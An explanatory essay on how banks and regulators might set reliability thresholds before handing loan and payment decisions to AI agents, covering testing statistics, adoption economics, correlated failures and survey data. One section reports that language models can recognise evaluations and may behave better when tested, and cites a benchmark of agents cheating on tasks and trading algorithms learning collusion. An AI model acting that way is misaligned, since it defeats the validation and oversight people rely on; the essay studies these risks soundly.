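Suppose a loan officer costs the bank $20 per decision and gets 2% of decisions wrong, while an AI system costs $0.50 per decision. If each error costs the bank L dollars, the officer costs $20 + 0.02L per decision on average. The system costs $0.50 + pL, where p is its error rate. Replacing the officer pays when the system's total is lower, which in general means

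p(AI) < p(human) + (human cost − AI cost) / L

If an error costs $1,000, the break-even error rate is 2% + $19.50/$1,000 = 3.95%, so the bank would gain from a system that makes almost twice as many mistakes as the officer. If an error costs $1,000,000, the break-even error rate is about 2.002%. The saving on wages hardly matters, and the system has to be about as accurate as the officer.

As long as the AI is cheaper, this break-even point never falls below the human error rate, so a bank that followed the formula would not require the AI to do better than a human. That changes if the AI's errors cost more than the officer's, for example because the same mistake in thousands of files leads to a class action. With a loss of $1,000 for each human error and $3,000 for each AI error, the AI's error rate has to stay below ($20 + $19.50)/$3,000, or about 1.3%.

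### Why a regulator may want fewer errors

L includes only the bank's loss. Suppose that wrongly refusing the woman who needs a van costs the bank $300 in interest. The bank's break-even point is then 8.5%. If she also loses $15,000 because she cannot work without the van, the combined loss is $15,300 and the break-even point falls to 2.13%. A regulator who counted her loss would allow about a quarter as many errors as the bank would.

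The bank's loss is also limited to its capital. A lender with $5 million of capital loses at most that amount even if its agent does $50 million of damage, and its creditors and customers bear the rest. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) finds a related problem in a mathematical model of cyberattacks that spread between firms using AI agents. Each firm spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows as the harm spreads further. The parameters are illustrative, so the model shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

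When decisions cost less, an institution may also make more of them. A bank that makes 200,000 decisions a year with a 2% error rate makes 4,000 mistakes. If the lower cost leads it to consider ten times as many applications, it makes 40,000 mistakes at the same error rate. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, takes a similar view of robotaxis. He considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but thinks robotaxis must become "magnitudes safer" to expand (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

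A strict limit also causes harm, because people keep making mistakes while the system is out of use. If the system errs in 1% of cases and the regulator insists on 0.1%, the bank's 200,000 applicants suffer 2,000 extra errors in each year of delay. Waymo, the robotaxi company, makes this argument on its safety page, citing a model from the research organisation RAND in which deploying slightly better-than-human cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. The argument assumes that someone already knows the system is better than people, which is difficult to establish.

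### The rule of three

Suppose the limit is one wrong decision in 1,000. The validators give the system n cases and it gets all of them right. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The test is convincing only if a system at or above the limit would be unlikely to pass it. By convention "unlikely" means 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence:

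(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 the exact answer is 2,995 cases.

The 95% figure describes the test, which a system that errs exactly once in 1,000 cases would pass one time in twenty. The probability that this particular system is good enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the validators had reason to believe beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that an observer with no prior beliefs who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

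The test is also harder to pass than the limit suggests. A system that errs once in 2,000 cases is twice as good as it needs to be, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without an error. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to err only once in about 58,000 cases. Validators can allow a few errors if they use more cases, about 4,740 for one error and 6,300 for two. But they should decide how many errors to allow before the test begins. If they extend the test each time the system fails, they will pass bad systems more often than the intended 5% of the time.

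At a bank with 200,000 applications a year, 2,995 cases arrive in less than six days. At twenty minutes each, checking them would take staff about 1,000 hours, which a small team could finish in a few weeks. This works for errors that a checker can recognise at once, such as a misread payslip, but not for misjudging who will repay. Still, the number of cases alone cannot delay the handover of ordinary loan decisions for long. When validation takes a year, the cause is probably documentation, the wait for outcomes or disagreement about what counts as an error.

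The number of cases needed grows if the limit has to hold for smaller groups. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 separately for ten kinds of borrower takes 29,950 cases. The number grows much faster if the failure is rare. Suppose the agent also sends payments, and the bank wants fewer than one catastrophic payment in a million. To show this, the bank would need 3 million payments without a catastrophe, which would take fifteen years at 200,000 payments a year.

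Small advantages over people are also hard to prove. With $1,000,000 at stake, the bank's break-even error rate was 2.002%, and the officer's error rate was 2%. If the system's true error rate were exactly 2%, the bank would need about 140 million cases for an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below break-even. If the true rate were 1%, it would need only a few hundred. So a bank that insists on statistical proof for its most expensive decisions will hand them over only to a system that is clearly better than its staff, even though the bank's formula would allow handing them to one that is just as good.

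Testing costs also belong in that formula. If validation costs $1 million and the system makes 200,000 decisions before the bank replaces it, validation adds $5 to the cost of each decision. With a loss of $1,000 per error, this lowers the break-even error rate from 3.95% to 3.45%. At a bank that makes only 20,000 decisions, validation adds $50 to each, and even an error-free system would cost more than the officer.

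### Road deaths and flight hours

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, about twelve and a half years.

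That is the best case because it assumes nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release.

When they wrote, Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo had earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so it should have passed 275 million in July. This doesn't complete the test, which requires driving those miles without a death. Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths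 alone.

Waymo gathered these miles by operating without drivers on public roads. Regulators let the cars carry passengers long before 275 million miles of evidence could have existed. If they had demanded that evidence first, the company would have had to produce it with safety drivers on board, at enormous expense, and the handover would have come much later or not at all. Regulators who set a threshold for rare failures therefore either block the handover or accept some other proof at the start and get the statistical evidence later.

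More frequent failures are easier to measure. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on comparable surface streets. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but not necessarily in proportion. A machine could avoid nearly all ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people in situations an ordinary driver would handle easily.

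For airliners, a common limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by the rule of three requires 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers an even stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Just waiting for the first failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

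The limit is reasonable. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, a critical system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, and an airliner has many such systems. Aviation regulators have to rely on evidence other than testing to show that a system meets the limit.

| Limit | Trials needed without a failure | Time to collect them |
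|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong loan decision in 1,000 | 2,995 decisions | 6 days of applications at a bank with 200,000 a year |
| 1 catastrophic payment in 1 million | 3 million payments | 15 years at 200,000 payments a year |
| 77 road injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 9 weeks with 100 test cars |
| 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 test cars |
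| 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years with one aircraft |

Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining faults are the ones testing is least likely to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

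Simulation helps more, at least for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, could meet their requirement after little more than a year of testing. A loan agent is closer to this than a flight computer is, since a bank can replay years of applications in a few days. But the bank still has to judge each answer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt was now about the test equipment and the means of judging the results. If a bank uses a second AI model as the judge and that model misses 30% of errors, a run of 2,995 cases with no detected errors supports a limit of only about 1 in 700.

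### When a clean record proves less

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. Sataua reports that on 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into the same active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Counting these as three independent failures would overstate how often the software meets something it cannot handle, while counting hundreds of uneventful trips past one easy set of roadworks as independent successes would understate it. The same problem arises with loan files. Suppose the 2,995 test cases come from 150 employers, with about twenty applicants each, and errors within each employer have a correlation of 0.5 because its payslips share a layout. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, which leaves the bank with the equivalent of about 285 independent cases, enough to support a limit of roughly 1 in 95.

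The assumption fails in another way when a bank uses one model to check another. If each model errs in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both err on the same case once in 10,000 cases. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this estimate is too optimistic even for programs written by separate teams, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, if a tenth of the loan files are difficult and both models err in 9.1% of those but only 0.1% of the rest, each still has an average error rate of 1%, but both err on the same file about once in 1,200 files. Errors can also affect several banks at once if they use the same supplier's model.

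Conditions have to stay the same too. A program's reliability depends on its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to carry a figure over from one environment to another. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers only on surface streets, because it has few freeway miles. Its excellent record there was not evidence of how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane. On 11 November 2026, after the incident with the three cars and another in which a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua quotes the state's description of the cars as an "imminent hazard". Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in these incidents, so they would not have shown up in its injury statistics. A bank that tests its agent during a boom, on applicants who have no reason yet to exploit its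 weaknesses, similarly lacks evidence of how the agent will perform when those conditions change.

Another assumption is that the system tested is the one in use. Waymo pools miles from all its software releases, arguing that dividing them would weaken the statistics. This is a sensible way to measure the whole programme's effect, but the result is an average over past versions, and a new release might be better or worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that testing can rule this out only if the software is run for a long time again. Waymo took corrective action after earlier construction-zone incidents in May 2026, yet according to California its cars continued to enter active construction zones.

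The supplier's update schedule limits how low an error rate a bank can demonstrate. If a new version arrives every six weeks, a bank with 200,000 applications a year sees about 23,000 per version. Even if it tests the system on all of them and finds no errors, it can only show that the error rate is below 1 in 7,700 before the next version arrives and testing has to start again. That is more than enough for loan decisions but far too little for catastrophic payments. The bank could add test cases by replaying old applications, as long as they still resemble new ones.

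### Systems that can recognise a test

Unlike a scorecard, a language model may give different output when it is being tested, because the text of a test can reveal that it is a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on those of ordinary chats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

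The experiment by Needham and colleagues measured whether models recognise tests, not whether they behave differently in them. But the rule of three assumes that test cases are a random sample of future cases. If a model recognises 90% of the test cases and behaves better in those, only the other 10% give the bank evidence about normal use. A clean run of 2,995 cases then counts as about 300 and supports a limit of 1 in 100. If the model recognises every case and behaves better in all of them, a clean run of any length supports no limit.

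More loan files also won't reveal a failure that depends on an opportunity. An agent might behave well for years because it never has access to anything worth misusing, such as the bank's payment system. Testers can simulate that access, but the model may notice that it is being tested. Running the agent silently alongside loan officers on live applications makes the test more realistic, though the agent still has no power to act on its decisions.

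Where a bank cannot measure the chance of a failure, it can limit the damage. It could cap each payment at $10,000 and the agent's daily total at $500,000, and enforce both caps in a payment system that the agent cannot change. The bank then loses at most $500,000 a day, whatever the agent does. It has to test the caps, which are simple conventional software, but can worry less about the agent. This is compatible with Nagaraj and Lee's model, in which monitoring cannot replace prevention if the harm is irreversible and review comes too late to stop it. Payment caps are easy to define, but bad advice and unfair refusals have no obvious equivalent. Caps also keep the agent at a lower level of autonomy. For rare or strategic failures, then, the lack of proof is a good reason to limit a handover, not just to delay it until the tests are finished.

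### Current measurements of agents

The best-known measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops to a given level. Late in 2025, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 4 hours and 49 minutes. For an 80% chance, the tasks had to be much shorter, at 27 minutes. Newer models manage much longer tasks, but the gap between the 50% and 80% figures matters for thresholds because banks don't hand over decisions at 50% reliability.

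Even 80% success means one failure in five, which is 200 times the limit of 1 in 1,000. Extending METR's curve to 99.9% gives an answer that depends almost entirely on the assumed shape. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of work, a 50% length of 4 hours and 49 minutes implies a 99.9% length of about 25 seconds. Fitting METR's usual type of curve through the 50% and 80% figures instead gives a fraction of a second. A few hundred tasks are too few to determine the 99.9% length, since showing 99.9% success at even one task length takes 2,995 runs without a failure. METR's lengths show which tasks are worth considering for handover, but not whether a loan agent meets a strict threshold, because an agent can be much more reliable on a narrow task with good checks than on average across varied software work.

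Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish reliability from average success. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

Their measure of consistency shows why an average success rate can mislead. They run each task several times, calculate the agent's success rate p on that task, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten kinds of loan file, which gives it a score of 0.64. Another always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, such as files from self-employed applicants. It scores 1, though both agents average 90% across the ten kinds. The bank can use the second agent by sending self-employed applicants to a loan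 officer, whereas the first agent could go wrong on any file. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a high score alone is not enough.

Predictability helps for a similar reason. If an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, the bank can let it decide the confident cases and hand off the rest. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall score, because averaging would make an agent look good if it behaved well 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm the other 1%. Their results give reason to distrust a threshold that consists of a single accuracy figure. They do not provide an error rate for any bank's agent, and newer models may have narrowed the gap between reliability and accuracy.

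In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures something closer to misconduct: how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios built for the purpose. The best model cheated in 0.8% of runs and the worst in 62.8%, so a bank could reasonably reject the worst models on this evidence.

The rates do not apply to everyday work, where chances to cheat may be rare. If one loan file in 1,000 gave a model a chance like those in the scenarios, the best model would cheat in about 8 files per million and the worst in about 628. Both would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000. But nobody knows how common such chances are in a bank, and repeated runs of 25 scenarios are far from independent samples of everything an agent might encounter. A low rate could also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise the scenarios as tests.

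Finance does not yet have a standard measurement of this kind. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. Mike Hsu formerly led the OCC as acting comptroller. Under the proposal, a bank would specify the level of autonomy, setting, actions and controls for which it claims an agent is reliable. It would test the claim in repeated runs, some with tool failures or attempts to make the agent do something prohibited. Certain failures would block approval regardless of the average result. The claim would expire after a set period, or earlier if the bank changed the model, its tools or its access in a way that could affect the result.

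This deals sensibly with changing systems and conditions, but it cannot reduce the number of trials needed to test for a rare failure. The working draft does not specify minimum test results, which are to be set before each evaluation. Hsu and colleagues believe that banks are adopting agents more slowly than the technology warrants because regulators and customers cannot easily assess them. They do not measure that delay, and some of them work for MLCommons, the non-profit that would sponsor the standard. If they are right, a clear and achievable threshold would speed up the handover of common, checkable decisions, for which a few thousand test cases are enough.

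## Economic theory of slower adoption, displacement and shared failures

A bank can find out in a few weeks whether a loan agent misreads payslips, but it takes much longer to learn whether handing lending to AI will cause a new kind of serious harm. Regulators have to set the pace of the handover before they know this, and economists have modeled that choice.

### Why it can pay to wait

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which would come at a random time and damage every sector then using the technology. The damage varies by sector and grows with the technology's capability. After the disaster, some sectors can switch back to the old technology and others cannot.

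Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Each quiet year makes a disaster less likely:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, μ falls to about 8% after twenty quiet years and 3% after forty. A sector should switch once

this year's gain from switching > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck)

where η is the probability that it cannot switch back. Sectors with little to lose pass this test early and dangerous ones pass it late, so the best path is gradual. Waiting costs some output, but it reduces the risk of being stuck with a harmful technology.

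In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and η is one half. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. According to their formula, the least harmful sector should switch after about 18 years and the most harmful after about 43. If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, these waits become 9 and 59 years. Faster growth gives safe sectors a reason to start sooner. In dangerous sectors, it makes a disaster more damaging, and a few years' delay matters less because most of the benefit lies far in the future.

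These dates are not reliable enough to plan by, because they depend on the 20%, which Acemoglu and Lensman chose by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts to allow for lesser harms. The model is more useful for showing how η affects timing. If η is a quarter instead of a half, the most harmful sector can switch after 34 years instead of 43. A bank that keeps enough trained loan officers to take decisions back could therefore justify an earlier handover than one that has dismissed them.

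Firms left to themselves switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, firms count only the square root of the damage, so those in a sector where damage is five times output act as if it were 2.2 times output and switch after about 31 years. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

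A uniform tax would slow adoption but could not correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Correcting the order through taxes would require a separate rate for each sector, and setting those rates requires detailed knowledge of the damage. The alternative is to bar the sectors with the greatest potential for social harm from adopting the technology until a certain date and leave the rest free to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, though in finance the term usually means a supervised trial. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation, as long as firms ignore part of the damage.

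That supports stricter rules in sectors such as banking and medicine, but only partly supports reliability thresholds. In the model, the restriction ends when years without a disaster have made one unlikely. Under a threshold, it ends when a particular system passes its tests, which a good loan agent could do in its first month, while μ is still 20%.

### What if nobody learns by waiting?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this assumption "lab learning". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he replaces it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm rises with use. Under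 this assumption, delaying adoption also delays the knowledge that was supposed to justify the delay.

The disagreement is easiest to see in a two-year example. Suppose a loan agent is worth $1 million a year to a bank and its customers, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would do $11 million of damage a year. The expected result in the first year is a loss of $100,000. If the bank learns by the end of that year that there is no flaw, it can expect to gain $1 million in the second. In the table, "testing" means that a year of tests reveals any flaw, even if the bank doesn't use the agent. "Use" means that only live decisions can reveal a flaw, so full use is certain to find it and half use has a 50% chance.

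| Choice in the first year | Expected two-year value if testing reveals the flaw | Expected two-year value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $900,000 | $0 |
| Start in all branches, with the option to withdraw | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Start in all branches, with no way back | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Start in half the branches, with no way back | $350,000 | $100,000 |

Waiting is the best choice if testing reveals the flaw. If only use reveals it, a bank that waits a year learns nothing, still expects a loss, and never starts. It would do better to start and accept the first year's expected loss in order to learn about the flaw. The choice between the two papers therefore depends on whether evidence of harm arrives without use.

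How much use is sensible also depends on whether adoption can be reversed. If the bank cannot withdraw the agent, starting in every branch is not worthwhile, but starting in half of them is still worth $100,000. More generally, Gans finds that when people learn only through use and cannot reverse adoption, an optimistic planner should adopt more slowly than one who expects to learn nothing, while a pessimistic planner may have reason to adopt faster. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may speed up learning or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later research.

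For a bank, each assumption holds for some harms. Validators can catch misread payslips before launch, but they cannot yet observe how applicants will exploit the agent once its weaknesses become known, or how quickly loan officers will lose their skills. Gans similarly distinguishes direct effects, which a laboratory can identify, from effects that depend on how people respond. Waymo's driverless miles are another example of learning by doing.

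Limits on damage make the dispute less important. Gans argues that the more a planner invests in reducing harm, the less it needs to learn beforehand. For example, a cap on loan size lets the bank gather real evidence while limiting its losses, unlike a threshold that allows either full use or none. Delay can also discourage developers. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. This finding concerns legal uncertainty more than standards of proof, and a bank's validators may create less uncertainty if they say in advance what a system must do to pass.

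### Where the blocked decisions go

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, sectors cannot take business from one another, so restricting one has no effect on the rest. But a loan applicant whose bank is slow can go to another lender. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a paper on regulating risks from climate to AI, lists reactions to regulatory policies among four features that make emerging technologies hard to regulate.

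Suppose a bank's AI would do expected harm of h_r per decision, and a rule stops it from taking those decisions. A share s of them reappears at firms under lighter rules, where the expected harm is h_u. Total harm changes by s × h_u − h_r per decision, so it falls only if

s < h_r / h_u

If the expected harm per decision is $2 at the bank and $5 elsewhere, the break-even share is 40%. For 100,000 decisions, the rule removes $200,000 of expected harm at the bank. It adds $150,000 elsewhere if 30% of the decisions move, and $300,000 if 60% do. If the regulator also supervised the other firms and reduced their expected harm to $2.50 per decision, the break-even share would rise to 80%. If the other firms are safer than the bank, displacement reduces expected harm whatever share of decisions moves.

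This simple condition treats every decision that does not move as harmless. In fact, some applicants stay with the bank and wait for a loan officer, who also makes mistakes, and others give up. Let k be the share that stays with loan officers, h_p the expected harm from the officers' errors, w the cost of the delay, and v what an applicant loses by going without. The rule then reduces total harm only if

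s × h_u + k × (h_p + w) + (1 − s − k) × v < h_r

Suppose that of every 100 applicants, 20 go to another lender, 70 wait for a loan officer and 10 give up. The 20 who leave suffer expected harm of $5 each, or $100 in total. If the officers' errors cause half as much expected harm as the AI's, or $1 per decision, they add $70. The total of $170 is less than the $200 expected if the AI made all 100 decisions. If the delay also costs each of the 70 another $0.50, and each of the 10 who give up loses $4, the total rises to $245. The rule then does net harm even though only 20% of the decisions moved to another lender, half the break-even share in the simple version.

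The result could easily reverse. If each wrong refusal by the AI caused someone to lose a business, h_r would be far above $2 and a delay of a few weeks would hardly matter. The hardest quantity to estimate is probably s. Economists have measured how lending moved away from banks after earlier rules, but an applicant might respond differently to a slow decision than to a high price. The movement may also outlast the rule, since a customer who has opened an account elsewhere has little reason to return once her old bank's agent passes its tests.

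### Twenty banks, one model

So far the harm at one bank has not depended on what happens at the others. Suppose a country has 20 banks, and each must show that its lending system has at most a 1% chance a year of failing badly, for example by refusing most sound borrowers for a week. Every system just meets the limit. In one case, the systems fail independently. In the other, all the banks use the same model from one supplier, and a fault in it makes all 20 systems fail badly.

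| | Independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank's system fails in a year | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |

A validator at any of the banks finds a 1% risk in both cases and approves the system. The shared model looks better for a while, because most years pass without a failure anywhere. When one bank's system fails, its applicants can go to 19 others, and the damage might be $10 million. When all 20 fail, applicants have no other bank to go to, and the damage might be $2 billion, ten times the damage of 20 separate failures. The expected cost is then about $2 million a year with independent systems and $20 million with the shared model.

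Adding banks makes widespread failure less likely only if their systems are independent. In the worst 1% of years, an average of about 10% of systems fail when there are 20 independent ones, and about 3% when there are 200. With a shared model, the figure is 100% however many banks there are. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this: when firms share a model, losses in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain level, and adding firms does not lower that level. They add that agents that defer to one another can fail together even without a shared fault, especially if they defer more under stress. A shared model is also an attractive target for attackers, because breaking it once may give them access to every firm that uses it.

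Thresholds may even lead more banks to use the same model. If validation is expensive, a bank will tend to buy a model that other banks have already approved, since the supplier can hand over existing test results. The banks' validators then rely on much the same tests, so if one misses a weakness, the others probably will too. However, using a variety of models means that some banks use one that fails more often. If the alternatives to the best model each fail in 2% of years, independence doubles the expected number of failures. The extra failures may be worth accepting for lending as a whole, but no single bank has much reason to accept them. Gans gives another reason to keep several designs in use: if a harm is discovered after one design dominates, there may be nothing safer to switch to.

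*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from Santander's AI laboratory, describes another way separate checks can miss a joint result. It considers lending agents that lower an applicant's score when the score is uncertain. Suppose two applicants both deserve a score of 700, and approval requires 680. The agent deducts 10 points from the applicant with a long credit history and 30 from the one with hardly any, so only the first gets the loan. If validators check only that applicants with the same final score get the same decision, every agent passes. Yet people with little credit history get fewer loans than equally reliable people with long histories, and if all the agents work the same way, applying to another lender won't help.

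The example is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. Each of these agents already treats the two groups differently, so a validator who compared approval rates at her own bank would notice. The choice of test is as much to blame as testing each agent separately. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues themselves call the result modest, and they have no evidence from agents in production. Another of their categories, in which individually harmless permissions combine to allow something nobody authorised, fits the problem better. For instance, one agent might be allowed to change a customer's address and another to post a new card to the address on file. Together they could send the card to a thief, though each would pass a review of its own permissions.

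### Harm when every system works

In these examples a model or the test is flawed, but firms can also do damage together when every system works as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a November 2026 warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. The committee thinks widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if each agent pursues its intended objective.

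Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits, 30% of which belong to customers whose AI agents look for the best safe return. One afternoon, a rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble. Each agent compares the small cost of moving its customer's money with the small chance of losing access to it, and reasonably decides to move it. Together, the agents withdraw £3 billion before the bank's treasurer has called a meeting, which may make the rumour true. An error rate would not capture this risk, because no agent made an error. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned on 16 November that agents could accelerate runs on deposits, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

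Firms can fail together without sharing a supplier if their systems learn from similar data and pursue similar goals. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, cite August 2007, when forced sales by one or more large quantitative funds spread losses to many others that had no formal connection to them but had independently built similar portfolios. People had designed the funds' strategies. In Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation, which uses synthetic data and two trading agents, crowding raises the risk of simultaneous losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. They also describe research by Dou and colleagues in which trading algorithms learned to sustain collusive profits without being told to cooperate. Testing one algorithm against past prices could not reveal this collusion, because past prices do not react to its trades.

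The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far, and does not claim that any of this is imminent. It wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. Its warning about what could happen is a judgement based on theory and older episodes such as 2007, rather than on losses that agents have already caused.

### Tools for the whole system

A natural reply is that validators were never meant to catch these failures. A bank's own credit checks cannot detect a housing bubble either, and central banks use stress tests for that. A supervisor could ask all 20 banks what they would do if a particular model were unavailable for a week, or began rejecting every self-employed applicant, and combine their answers. No bank could do this alone, because it does not know what the others depend on.

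The Bank of England has started something similar. Its tests use scenario analysis and simulations and look at herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank was responding to criticism from Parliament's Treasury Committee that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach. In Project Logos, which it runs with the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. This is an attempt to get some of the benefits of learning by doing without the damage, but the result depends on how closely the simulated agents resemble those that firms will use. An agent that recognises a simulation may also trade differently in it.

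Supervisors can also examine a supplier directly instead of leaving each bank to rely on whatever documents it can obtain. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". In Britain, the Treasury Committee has pressed the government to bring major AI and cloud firms under the regime for critical third parties before the end of 2026, according to AllMind, a financial analysis site. That regime mainly addresses disruption to services, so supervisors would also need to test the quality of decisions, because a model can run without interruption and still refuse the wrong people.

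Nagaraj and Lee argue that observation is not enough and that only limits on shared dependence, set in advance, can reduce the lower bound on the worst losses. That again assumes that review comes too late, which is plausible for a payment that settles in seconds but less so for a wrongly refused loan. Suppose no model may serve more than five of the 20 banks, and the four models fail independently, each with a 1% chance a year. Some model then fails in about 4% of years, compared with 1% if all the banks share one model, but each model's failure stops lending at only five banks, and applicants can still go to the other 15. Supervisors would be accepting more frequent failures to avoid one that stops lending at all 20 banks.

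These tools complement thresholds. Validation limits how often each system fails, and a supervisor who can see the whole market can limit how many fail together. Both depend on banks being able to operate without the AI. The Bank of England is researching "kill switches" for trading agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A switch that stopped a faulty lending model at 20 banks would also stop their lending unless they still had enough loan officers to take over.

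## Surveys of how much autonomy financial firms grant

How badly such a switch would disrupt a bank depends on how many decisions it has already handed to AI. The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, which reports the fourth survey by the Bank and the FCA. Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies sent in 196 responses, but only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which included the questions about agents.

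### What British firms let agents do

DIGIT gives the share of those 105 firms that had agents at each level of autonomy. A firm could report several levels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | 80% | 84 |
| Act within fixed rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act, with a person's approval for some actions | 22% | 23 |
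| Act broadly on their own | 2% | 2 |

Only two of the 105 firms reported broadly autonomous agents, too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 105 were a random sample of British finance, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6.7%. They are not a random sample, and the regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part. The firms were also answering their own supervisors, so any with very autonomous agents had a reason to understate that autonomy.

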